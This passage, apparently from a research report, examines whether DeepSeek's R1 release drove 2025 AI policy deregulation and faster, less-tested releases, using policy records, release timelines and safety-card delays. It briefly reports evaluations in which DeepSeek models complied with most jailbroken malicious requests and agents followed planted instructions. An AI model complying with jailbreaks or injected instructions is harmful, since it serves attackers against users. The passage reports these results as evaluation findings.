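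David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, did connect R1 to safety rules. He posted the same day that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. But Trump had revoked the order a week earlier, so R1 could not have prompted the decision Sacks was using it to defend. His premise was also doubtful, because China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. "Hamstrung" also seems too strong, since Biden's order had led to one mandatory survey.

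The experts Meyer interviewed or quoted that week mostly expected R1 to affect federal funding and chip policy. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James predicted more federal support for AI research and infrastructure. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected the White House to keep its export controls on advanced chips, because DeepSeek had admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Safety rules hardly came up, perhaps because the main federal one was already gone.

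Others did expect R1 to weaken safety policy. *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release* (10 February 2025), from the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, predicted that the bipartisan consensus in favour of guardrails might weaken because of the rivalry that R1 had exposed and the growing influence among Republicans of "accelerationists", who think that slowing AI down for safety is itself immoral. Investors such as Marc Andreessen had brought that view into the party before R1, so even this prediction rests partly on R1 and partly on a political shift that had already begun.

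### Paris, Munich and Brussels in February

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI in Paris on 11 February, at an international summit that had begun in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not mention R1, though the speech would have been a natural place to do so if R1 had been behind the policy turn.

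Vance named neither DeepSeek nor China in his speech, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He warned about "authoritarian regimes" and about cheap, subsidised technology that is "too good to be true", which many listeners could have taken as a reference to DeepSeek, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. He argued against regulation on other grounds, saying that strict rules would protect large companies from start-ups, that European law burdened American firms, and that officials had used AI to promote political views. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris that week, wrote in *reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit* that the main themes were roughly what people had expected.

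Vance may have left China out for diplomatic reasons, so his silence is only moderate evidence. But he also said that the action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", so the administration had settled the plan's position on regulation five months before publishing it. More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). The UK did not sign it either.

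Three days later, at a security conference in Munich, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The renaming of this government team, which tests frontier models, became a common example of governments turning away from safety. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* mentions DeepSeek once, as a sign of how suddenly innovation can arrive. But Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on threats such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, and that it would leave bias and freedom of speech to others.

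The press release from Kyle's department, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention DeepSeek, and in it Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department, which also does not mention DeepSeek. The government had already published its blueprint for growth through AI on 13 January, a week before R1's release.

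One part of the announcement does fit R1 closely. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Until then, its partners had mainly been American companies with closed models, and R1 was an open model from China. If R1 had any effect on the institute, it was probably to widen the range of models it tested.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced on the day of Vance's speech that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive. The directive, proposed in 2022, was meant to make it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue, for example by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. The withdrawal mattered for safety because damages are one of the outside reasons for caution that Askell and colleagues identified. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among EU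 lawmakers, who had been stuck on the proposal for more than two years.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the Commission had given in to Washington, though the timing made it look as if it had. The Commission could hardly have drafted its annual work programme in response to a speech on the same day, and it was already under pressure to cut rules. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had told it in September 2024 that EU regulation was holding back the bloc's technology companies. R1 may have strengthened his argument, but it isn't needed to explain why the Commission dropped a stalled proposal.

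### DeepSeek as an argument in Congress

By April, DeepSeek came up routinely in Washington policy debates. On 8 April, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". *Transcript: House Hearing on DeepSeek* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) lists four witnesses: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy; Gregory Allen of CSIS; and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University.

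Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky it didn't yet have to worry about such a surprise from China. He now thought that China had caught up and that America had to "race ahead" because export controls could not contain Chinese AI. He recommended eight government actions.

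R1 had overturned his view of China, but his recommendations changed much less. Six of the eight, including support for open-source AI, a review of existing federal rules and attracting skilled immigrants, have footnotes citing at least one work from before R1. The recommendation most relevant to safety was that Congress should override, or put a moratorium on, what he counted as almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. There he cited only work from April 2025, but he had already argued for a moratorium in an R Street article in May 2024. R1 gave him a new and more urgent reason for policies he already favoured.

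Fist was concerned with what people would eventually use AI for. TechTarget quoted him as saying it would be "a big deal" when AI writes code, manages energy systems and makes military decisions. Those uses are as much a reason to want thoroughly tested models as to want a lead over China. Allen's testimony, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, concentrated on the progress in chips made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

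Stevens (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, questioned the Sputnik comparison in her opening statement. Lofgren (2025), the full committee's senior Democrat, agreed that R1 had woken many Americans up, but said that members had understood the threat to American leadership during the previous Congress and had written bipartisan bills about it. Worry about China was therefore a separate cause that had been affecting policy before R1.

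### How developers could carry the shock into policy

Developers alarmed by a rival also have a reason to lobby against safety rules. OpenAI did so in March 2025, in its response to the White House's request for advice on the action plan. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and said that R1 showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked the federal government to relieve AI companies of the many state AI bills then under discussion in return for voluntary cooperation, including on testing for national security risks. Otherwise, OpenAI warned, American firms would face burdensome state laws while their Chinese rivals did not. It also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using Huawei's equipment.

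But OpenAI had opposed state regulation before R1. In August 2024 it wrote to the sponsor of a California bill that would have required large developers to adopt safety protocols, arguing that frontier AI needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI, like Thierer, had made its request before the evidence it now cited existed.

R1 also did not push every developer in the same direction. It mostly gave people in the industry who already had a strategy a reason to press harder for it. Anthropic, in its submission that month, asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, build up its ability to test both American and foreign models, and tighten controls on chip exports. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had also asked for tighter export controls in January. In a post quoted by Fox Business, he wrote that DeepSeek was a wake-up call, "but it doesn't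 change the strategy".

Lobbying also makes the effect of policy harder to measure. A developer in a hurry may both cut its own testing and lobby against rules. Rules and testing would then weaken together even if the change in rules had no effect on testing.

### From argument to action

In May 2025 House Republicans acted on the complaint about state laws by passing a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. State attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Fear of China, which R1 had intensified, may have helped get the ban into the bill, but it was not enough to carry it through the Senate.

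Trump returned to the idea in December with an executive order that told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if the country was to dominate AI. A year after R1, Fortune (2026) quoted Sacks as still worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so by the end of 2025 the campaign had changed the rules developers might expect more than the rules they had to follow.

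On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, repeating the campaign's criticism of Biden's programme. CAISI continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. It was also given the job of assessing AI from foreign adversaries, including possible back doors. The new name follows from the promise to undo Biden's policy, but R1 more easily explains the work on foreign models.

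The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, a day after the 180-day deadline. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI and proposes more than 90 federal actions. Several would weaken government pressure on developers. For example, agencies would steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, and NIST would remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The plan mostly gave agencies instructions, and Trump had already removed the one binding federal safety requirement in January, so Fortune overstated the plan's effect when it wrote in 2026 that the plan had dismantled many regulations.

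Other parts of the plan would add to safety work. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the government would fund research into how models work and how to control them. Coding the whole plan as a single move away from safety would therefore misdescribe it.

R1's influence is easiest to see in two other proposals. CAISI was to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party talking points and censorship. The government was also to encourage American open-weight models, on the grounds that they could become global standards and so had strategic value. In February, Third Way had already counted this among the lessons of R1, and warned that Chinese models would strengthen authoritarian governments if American open models fell behind. The plan specified that each developer should decide for itself whether to release a model openly.

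### Where R1 led to restrictions

The measures that most clearly followed from R1 tightened policy only towards Chinese products. On 4 February the Australian government ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek from their systems and devices because of the data it collects, which the Chinese government could demand. Italy's data protection authority had blocked the app days earlier, and South Korea suspended new downloads later that month.

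In the week of the market fall, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, American investment in Chinese AI, and American AI research in China, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. In April, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek while the Commerce Department was tightening limits on chip exports to China, according to the law firm Mintz's briefing *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). The administration relaxed those limits in the summer. In June, members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would require the government to keep a list of AI made by foreign adversaries and would bar federal agencies from using it, with some exceptions.

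CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September. It compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The main findings were these:

- On software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- One of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance.
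- With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their way if they ran on DeepSeek's most secure model than if they ran on the American ones.

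The action plan had given CAISI this job, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to urge people to choose American AI, so some caution about the choice of tests is reasonable. The jailbreak finding, at least, is consistent with earlier testing. In January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them.

These results provide little evidence on whether American safety effort fell in 2025, because CAISI compared companies with each other at one time, not the same company before and after January. They are relevant to the competitive shock, though. R1 had alarmed American developers largely because of its price, and by September at least one American model performed similarly for less. The results also gave American companies a commercial reason to keep their safeguards strong, since a government agency was now advertising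 those safeguards as an advantage over a rival.

### Which steps R1 could have caused

| Step | Already in view before R1? | Did officials or supporters cite DeepSeek or China? | R1's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order, 20 January | Yes, Trump promised it in 2023 | Only afterwards | None |
| Replacement order, 23 January | Yes, in outline | No | Little or none |
| Vance's speech, 11 February | Yes, its main themes | Not by name | May have sharpened it |
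| EU drops its liability proposal, 11 February | Yes, lawmakers were stuck | Not in the stated reason | Little or none |
| UK institute renamed, 14 February | Partly, in the growth blueprint | DeepSeek once, in passing | May have hastened it and widened testing |
| Attempted ban on state AI laws, from May | Yes, as a proposal | Yes, often | May have hastened it |
| Safety Institute becomes CAISI, 3 June | Partly, in the promise to undo Biden's policy | Yes, as foreign adversaries | May have hastened it, and plausibly caused the work on foreign models |
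| AI Action Plan, 23 July | Ordered on 23 January | Yes, China | Plausibly caused the parts on open and Chinese models |
| Device bans, No Adversarial AI Act, DeepSeek evaluation | No | Yes | Caused or plausibly caused |

The policy documents provide little evidence that R1 caused the policy turn. Most of the steps that eased pressure on American developers have roots in 2023 and 2024, and the steps that R1 most plausibly caused are mostly aimed at Chinese models. R1 made the turn easier to defend and may have brought parts of it forward.

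Until the summer of 2025, the main changes in federal safety policy were the two January orders, and R1 did little to cause either. A study of the orders still has to separate their effect on developers from that of R1, which arrived the same week, but it need not allow for R1 having caused the orders. R1 is a partial confounder, however, for anything developers did in response to the action plan or the campaign against state laws.

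The same evidence limits how much R1 could have affected developers through policy in 2025. The ban on state laws failed in the Senate, the December order came too late to affect that year's releases, and the action plan removed no testing requirements because developers had none under federal law. If R1 reduced their safety effort through federal policy in 2025, it did so mainly by changing what they expected the government to require of them later.

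## Timelines: release dates and safety reports before and after R1

Most of the policy turn had roots in 2023 and 2024, and dates can also show whether developers' own decisions came before R1 and Trump's January orders. If OpenAI had already chosen a launch date when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, R1 did not cause that date. If a company was already publishing safety documents late in 2024, neither R1 nor the orders started that practice. Dates are much less useful for separating R1's effect from that of the orders, because Trump signed both orders within three days of R1's release.

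### How large the shock was, and for whom

The usual measure of the R1 shock is the fall in Nvidia's shares. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared that fall with what happened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger model that it sold at close to frontier prices. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, measured the change in closing prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026:

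| | Around R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |

Taboga warns that these are not estimates of the two models' effects. Companies were reporting their earnings during both windows, and the 2026 window also contained a wider fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Such news could have pushed prices either way, so he does not treat the falls even as upper limits on the models' effects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises the possibility in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that much of the January selling came from people trading on inside knowledge of Trump's policy announcements, but he offers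 no evidence. If he were right, the best-known number for the competitive shock would partly reflect the effect of policy.

Taboga's window covers a single day's trading, because 25 and 26 January were a weekend. Trump signed the replacement order on Thursday 23 January, so investors had all of Friday to react to it before the window's starting price was set. Monday's fall is therefore unlikely to be a reaction to either order, which makes the share price one of the few measures where the effects of R1 and the orders can be separated.

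But Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and does not compete with DeepSeek. Taboga, like CSIS, attributes the fall in Nvidia's shares to fears that developers would need fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia but might help companies that buy them. The four large American companies at the bottom of the table all build AI models. Their shares fell about 1% on average around R1, less than the S&P 500, and about 3.8% around Kimi K3. By that measure, Kimi K3 was the larger shock, the opposite of what Nvidia's shares suggest. This is a rough guide, since all four companies earn most of their money from other businesses, and Taboga had no January 2025 price for OpenAI or Anthropic.

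Customers also moved less than alarmed observers expected. Taboga estimated that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many companies' models, in the week beginning 20 January 2025. A year later they handled 62%, and total traffic had grown about fourteenfold. Their share then fell to 23% by July 2026. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, so losses to Chinese models should have appeared there early, but they barely did in the first year after R1. Nvidia's revenue, meanwhile, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If R1 hurried American developers in 2025, it was mostly because they expected to lose business.

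*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about five model families on the social network Bluesky between January 2025 and August 2026. The posts came from members of 17 communities, six formed around AI and eleven around academic subjects. DeepSeek had the highest peak of the five families, but posts about it then fell to a low level and never recovered to a comparable level. In nearly every group with enough data, attention to DeepSeek peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after 27 January 2025, when R1 became general news.

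AI researchers, computer scientists, engineers and people with a general interest in AI posted slightly more about DeepSeek soon after 20 January, while the other groups posted almost nothing about it for another week. Huynh and colleagues also estimated the rate at which people joined the discussion without having seen it among the accounts they followed. On 27 January, this rate was about 342 times its usual level among economists but only 19 times among AI researchers, probably because AI researchers also talked about DeepSeek in ordinary weeks.

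These are Bluesky users, not staff at frontier developers, but the staff presumably noticed R1 at least as early. A study that dates the R1 shock to 27 January, when the market fell, would therefore appear to have a week after Trump revoked Biden's order in which to measure the effect of the revocation alone, but developers had no such gap between the two events.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, measured how interest rates on US government debt moved around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, including R1. From fifteen trading days before a release to fifteen after, the rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open-weight ones. The rise is less certain than the fall. The results for Chinese and other open models did not differ meaningfully, so bond investors were probably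 not reacting to rivalry with China.

These results can be read as causal only if release dates are random with respect to everything else that moves interest rates. R1 fits this condition poorly because the fifteen trading days on either side of its release include Trump's inauguration and both AI orders. Björkegren's pattern doesn't depend on any single release, so this overlap barely changes his averages, but his method cannot isolate R1's effect.

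All three studies measure the shock but not safety effort. Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January did not know how long OpenAI was testing its next model.

### OpenAI had already scheduled o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1. Within a week, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that OpenAI had deployed the model "in response". Many others interpreted the release the same way.

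OpenAI had announced the timing six weeks earlier. On 20 December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 "shortly after that", according to Willison's *Live blog* (2024). Quartz reported the same plan. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman posted that OpenAI had "finalized a version" of o3-mini and hoped to ship it in about two weeks, or around 31 January, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025). NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon* also gave the end of January as the earlier target. Altman did promise after R1 to bring some releases forward, but o3-mini came out on the schedule he had given before R1.

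OpenAI had also set much of the safety-testing schedule for o3-mini before R1's release, while Biden was still president. In December it invited outside researchers to apply for early access to the model by 10 January, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*. Altman announced the final version seven days after that deadline. A researcher who got in on the first day had about four weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to test the model before OpenAI settled on a version, and one who applied on the last day had at most a week. OpenAI said this programme supplemented its formal testing, which may have taken longer.

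At launch, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had assessed o3-mini's risks with the same approach it used for o1. OpenAI's o3-mini system card (2025) is dated the same day. On the public record, the release most often called a reply to R1 came out on schedule and with its safety document.

R1 may have changed the terms on which OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI's model was the first reasoning model that people could use in ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI tripled the daily limit for two of its paid plans from 50 messages to 150. Neither Altman's post of 17 January nor Willison's notes on the December event mention these changes. Altman announced the free access on 23 January, when DeepSeek was already offering a reasoning model in a free app. The Turing Institute's researchers counted two price cuts by OpenAI in the days before they wrote. Developers can change prices and access quickly without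 reducing testing.

If a launch date was planned before R1 came out, R1 did not cause it, but competition still could have. When Willison wrote about o3 in December, he listed reasoning models that had already followed OpenAI's first ones, including DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and others from Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. OpenAI could have chosen the end of January in response to any of them.

Policy may have mattered in December too. In the same week as the livestream, Altman had said he would prefer a federal testing framework before companies released new reasoning models. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* noted that a January launch seemed to conflict with this. No such framework could have been ready in six weeks, and after Trump's election victory there was little reason to expect one. OpenAI scheduled the launch anyway, which suggests either that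 Altman never meant the framework as a condition for release or that the company had stopped waiting for one.

Altman promised in December that the full o3 would come shortly after o3-mini, but OpenAI released it on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. In February he had said that OpenAI would fold o3 into a later product, GPT-5, and he reversed that decision in April. So the company's most capable reasoning model reached the public later than it had planned before R1, perhaps by a month or two. This delay doesn't prove that OpenAI took more care with o3, but anyone who claims that R1 sped up OpenAI's releases has to explain why the largest one was delayed.

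### Deep Research and visible reasoning

It is harder to check whether R1 sped up the release of Deep Research, because OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date in advance. Researchers at the Turing Institute reported a conjecture that R1 would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but they thought it was too early to tell whether this had happened with Deep Research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February.

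OpenAI could not have built Deep Research in the thirteen days after R1, but it could have moved up the launch of a nearly finished product. The tool ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had shown in December. Google had launched its own tool, also called Deep Research, that same month, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry that was unrelated to China. OpenAI offered its tool at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month, and it published the system card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. That sequence is consistent with either a hurried launch or an ordinary staged one.

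Mowshowitz argued in June 2025 that R1 changed what American companies did. He said that DeepSeek's free app was popular because it showed users the model's reasoning, and that this forced other companies to show theirs and to release models and features sooner. He gives no dates for either effect, and the timeline supports one better than the other.

The claim about reasoning holds up well for OpenAI. Since releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024, the company had hidden the full reasoning and shown users only a summary. By early February 2025, Turing Institute researchers were describing mounting pressure on OpenAI to reveal it. On 6 February, OpenAI began to show a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. OpenAI reversed this established practice within 17 days of R1's release, on a feature where R1's app was better. Neither of Trump's orders explains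 the change, because Biden's order had never concerned what users could see. The claim is weaker for Google, which had already let people read the reasoning of its experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model in December.

The claim about earlier releases is less secure, partly because Mowshowitz himself argues that DeepSeek was lucky to release R1 just before a run of American releases. He adds that within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. If those releases were already on their way, a cluster of launches would have appeared even without R1. Companies may also have had finished models waiting. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold such models in reserve to answer rivals, but Taboga says that no public evidence confirms it.

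Mowshowitz also argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could and left known faults for an update in May, whereas American companies hold models back for longer. Comparing released models therefore makes the company that tests less look closer to the frontier than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer finishes a model six months before a Chinese rival finishes an equally good one. If the American company spends three months on testing and preparation and the rival spends two weeks, the public sees a gap of three and a half months. The American developer could make its rival look further behind by testing for less time. Competition would then have reduced its safety effort, even if the rival's technology had not advanced.

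### Counting the releases that set records

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table, new models set record scores on six dates in 2024 and seven in 2025.

One more record in the year after R1 is no evidence of a change in pace. If such releases arrived at random and at the same average rate in both years, 2025 would account for at least seven of the thirteen half the time. The more serious problem is that counts this small can reveal only a large change. If 2025 had brought twelve records, twice as many as 2024, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in 2025's favour about 12% of the time. 2025 would have needed fifteen records to bring that probability below the usual 5% threshold.

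The count also misses the kind of speedup people have in mind. A company that launches every model three weeks early still launches about the same number in a year. The count includes only models that set a capability record, so a developer that rushed out several weaker models would add nothing to it.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, nine months before R1 and seven months before Trump won the election. That date could be off by some months because few models set records. Epoch AI's method also looked for one main change of speed, so it could have missed a smaller one in 2025. But the largest acceleration in the data began while Biden's reporting requirement was in force and DeepSeek was little known outside the field.

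This is a pre-trend, so a faster release schedule in 2025 than in 2024 could simply be its continuation. If models were improving faster from the spring of 2024, developers would have had more to release and less time before each model went out of date, regardless of who was president.

### Safety documents that came late, or never came

The best public dates that bear on safety effort are those on system cards and model cards. Critics of the developers' record in 2025 usually cite three releases. OpenAI published its card for Deep Research 23 days after launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without any system card. Set beside other releases by the same two companies, they look like this:

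| Release | Launch | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, general release | 9 April 2024 | none of its own | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | same day | 0 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | same day | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 11 December 2024 | none by early April 2025 | over 100 days |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | same day | 0 |
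| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 25 March 2025 | mid-April 2025 | about 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | none | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | same day | 0 |

GPT-4o has the longest completed delay in the table. OpenAI launched it in May 2024, when Biden's order was in force and before R1 and the election. OpenAI said at launch that the model's risk did not exceed "Medium" on the company's own scale, but it took almost three months to publish the tests behind that statement. Free ChatGPT users had access to GPT-4o throughout that period, whereas only people paying $200 a month had access to Deep Research during its 23 days without a system card.

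OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, eight months before R1. If the conference influenced that date, as many people assumed, then competition between American companies was already affecting launches before R1.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. GPT-4 Turbo, an update to OpenAI's best model at the time, had not received its own card a year earlier either, so the omission was less of a break than it looks. But in 2025 journalists and researchers asked for the card, and OpenAI had to defend not publishing one.

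Google's record is the better evidence of a change. In February 2024, it published a technical report with safety results the day it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it argued that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow. But within days of the launch it let anyone use the model for free, so the release was not a small trial. Google had first left out a card in this way with Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, five weeks after the election and six weeks before R1. It made that model generally available in February, still without a card.

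The table doesn't show how common late documents were, because it lists the releases that critics noticed and a few that went smoothly. Other companies published theirs on time in the same months. Anthropic, for instance, published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on launch day in February 2025.

A late card is also weak evidence about testing. According to the Deep Research card, OpenAI had completed its safety tests before it launched the tool, which would mean only the writing was late. But the card contains ratings that people would have wanted on 2 February. OpenAI judged the tool to be a "Medium" risk in all four of its categories, including cybersecurity for the first time. For 23 days, customers were using the system OpenAI had rated riskiest of any it had released, and they could not see the ratings.

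Writing a card takes staff time, so a company that must publish it at launch may have to delay the launch. Publishing the card afterwards can let the company launch sooner without shortening any test. Late cards therefore suggest competition slightly more than a change in policy, since the January orders removed no duty to publish them. They don't suggest a response to DeepSeek in particular, because the same two companies had published cards late before.

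### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 is the clearest evidence that releases did not simply speed up after R1. Altman announced it in March 2025, after conceding that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, so the model is one of the more plausible effects of R1. He first expected to release it around June, then postponed it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something unexpected and worth waiting for.

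On 11 July, with the release due the following week, Altman postponed it again. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public. On the same day, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which immediately ranked among the best open-weight models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August, 25 days after the postponement.

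OpenAI delayed its release in July, although some accounts of competition and policy would have predicted a faster one. A strong Chinese open model had just appeared, the White House was about to publish an action plan encouraging American companies to release open weights, and no federal rule required any test. OpenAI used the delay to do more work on the danger it had named. Before the release, its researchers trained a version of the model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve. They concluded that even this version fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk.

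Some observers doubted Altman's explanation and suspected that OpenAI wanted time to improve its model because Kimi K2 had made it look unimpressive. The public dates fit both accounts. They also show why timing alone is weak evidence that o3-mini was a response to R1. OpenAI launched o3-mini eleven days after R1's release, but it postponed the later model on the day Kimi K2 came out. If timing were enough to show a response, a Chinese rival's success would have caused both a hurried launch and a delayed one.

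A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, so it can launch first and fix problems later. Because OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model, its delay in July is weak evidence of how it treated GPT-4.1 or Deep Research. The delay does show that pressure from a rival and the absence of a federal rule together were not enough to make OpenAI release every model as soon as it could.

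### Few firms, and three days between the causes

All ten releases in the table of safety documents came from OpenAI and Google, so a single decision can change the apparent pattern. Without GPT-4o, the longest delay among releases that eventually got a card would fall in 2025 instead of 2024. Without GPT-4.1, every 2025 release in the table would have had its card within about three weeks. The two companies also don't decide independently. If Google hurries a launch because OpenAI did, the two launches provide little more evidence about R1's effect than one would.

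The causes came too close together for launch dates to separate them. A developer would probably have cut a test in February or March whether it was responding to DeepSeek or to the replacement order. To tell these apart by timing alone, a researcher would need a dated decision from the three days between R1 and the replacement order, and even that would not separate R1 from the revocation, which came on the same day. Taboga's one-day window works because share prices can move within hours, but plans for testing a model take weeks to change, and companies don't publish the date on which they changed them.

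Companies could also have begun to adjust as soon as Trump won the election on 5 November 2024. A comparison that starts on 20 January 2025 would count any cut they made to safety work in December as part of the earlier trend, and so would understate the effect of policy. Google's missing model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash could be such a cut, or it could be an oversight in a busy month.

Moving the starting date back to the election does not solve the problem, because competition from China was growing at the same time. On 20 November, fifteen days after the vote, DeepSeek announced R1-Lite-Preview, its first reasoning model, and it released V3 in the last week of December. A developer that grew less careful that winter could have been responding to either the election or DeepSeek.

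## Testimony: what developers and testers said

Release dates don't show why a company released a model when it did, but the people who made the decisions or worked to the deadlines sometimes gave reasons. Their statements are useful here only if they link a cause to an effect. An executive may complain about DeepSeek, for example, without saying whether it led his company to hurry a launch or shorten testing.

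### Two chief executives after the market fall

Late on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". He ended by promising, "We will pull up some releases", which BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes in full. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took him to mean that OpenAI would bring some products forward.

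No other statement from 2025 links R1 to faster releases as directly as Altman's. He was in a position to know, he named a competitor as the only cause, and he made his promise of faster releases within a week of R1's release. But he did not mention testing or say which releases he meant. BGR guessed that he meant o3. If so, he broke the promise, because o3 came out later than he had planned before R1. Since o3-mini came out on schedule, Deep Research is the product most likely to have come out early.

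Altman also had a reason to sound quick that evening, when investors were asking whether American companies had lost their lead. His post is good evidence that R1 changed what he wanted people to expect of OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it changed the company's launch dates.

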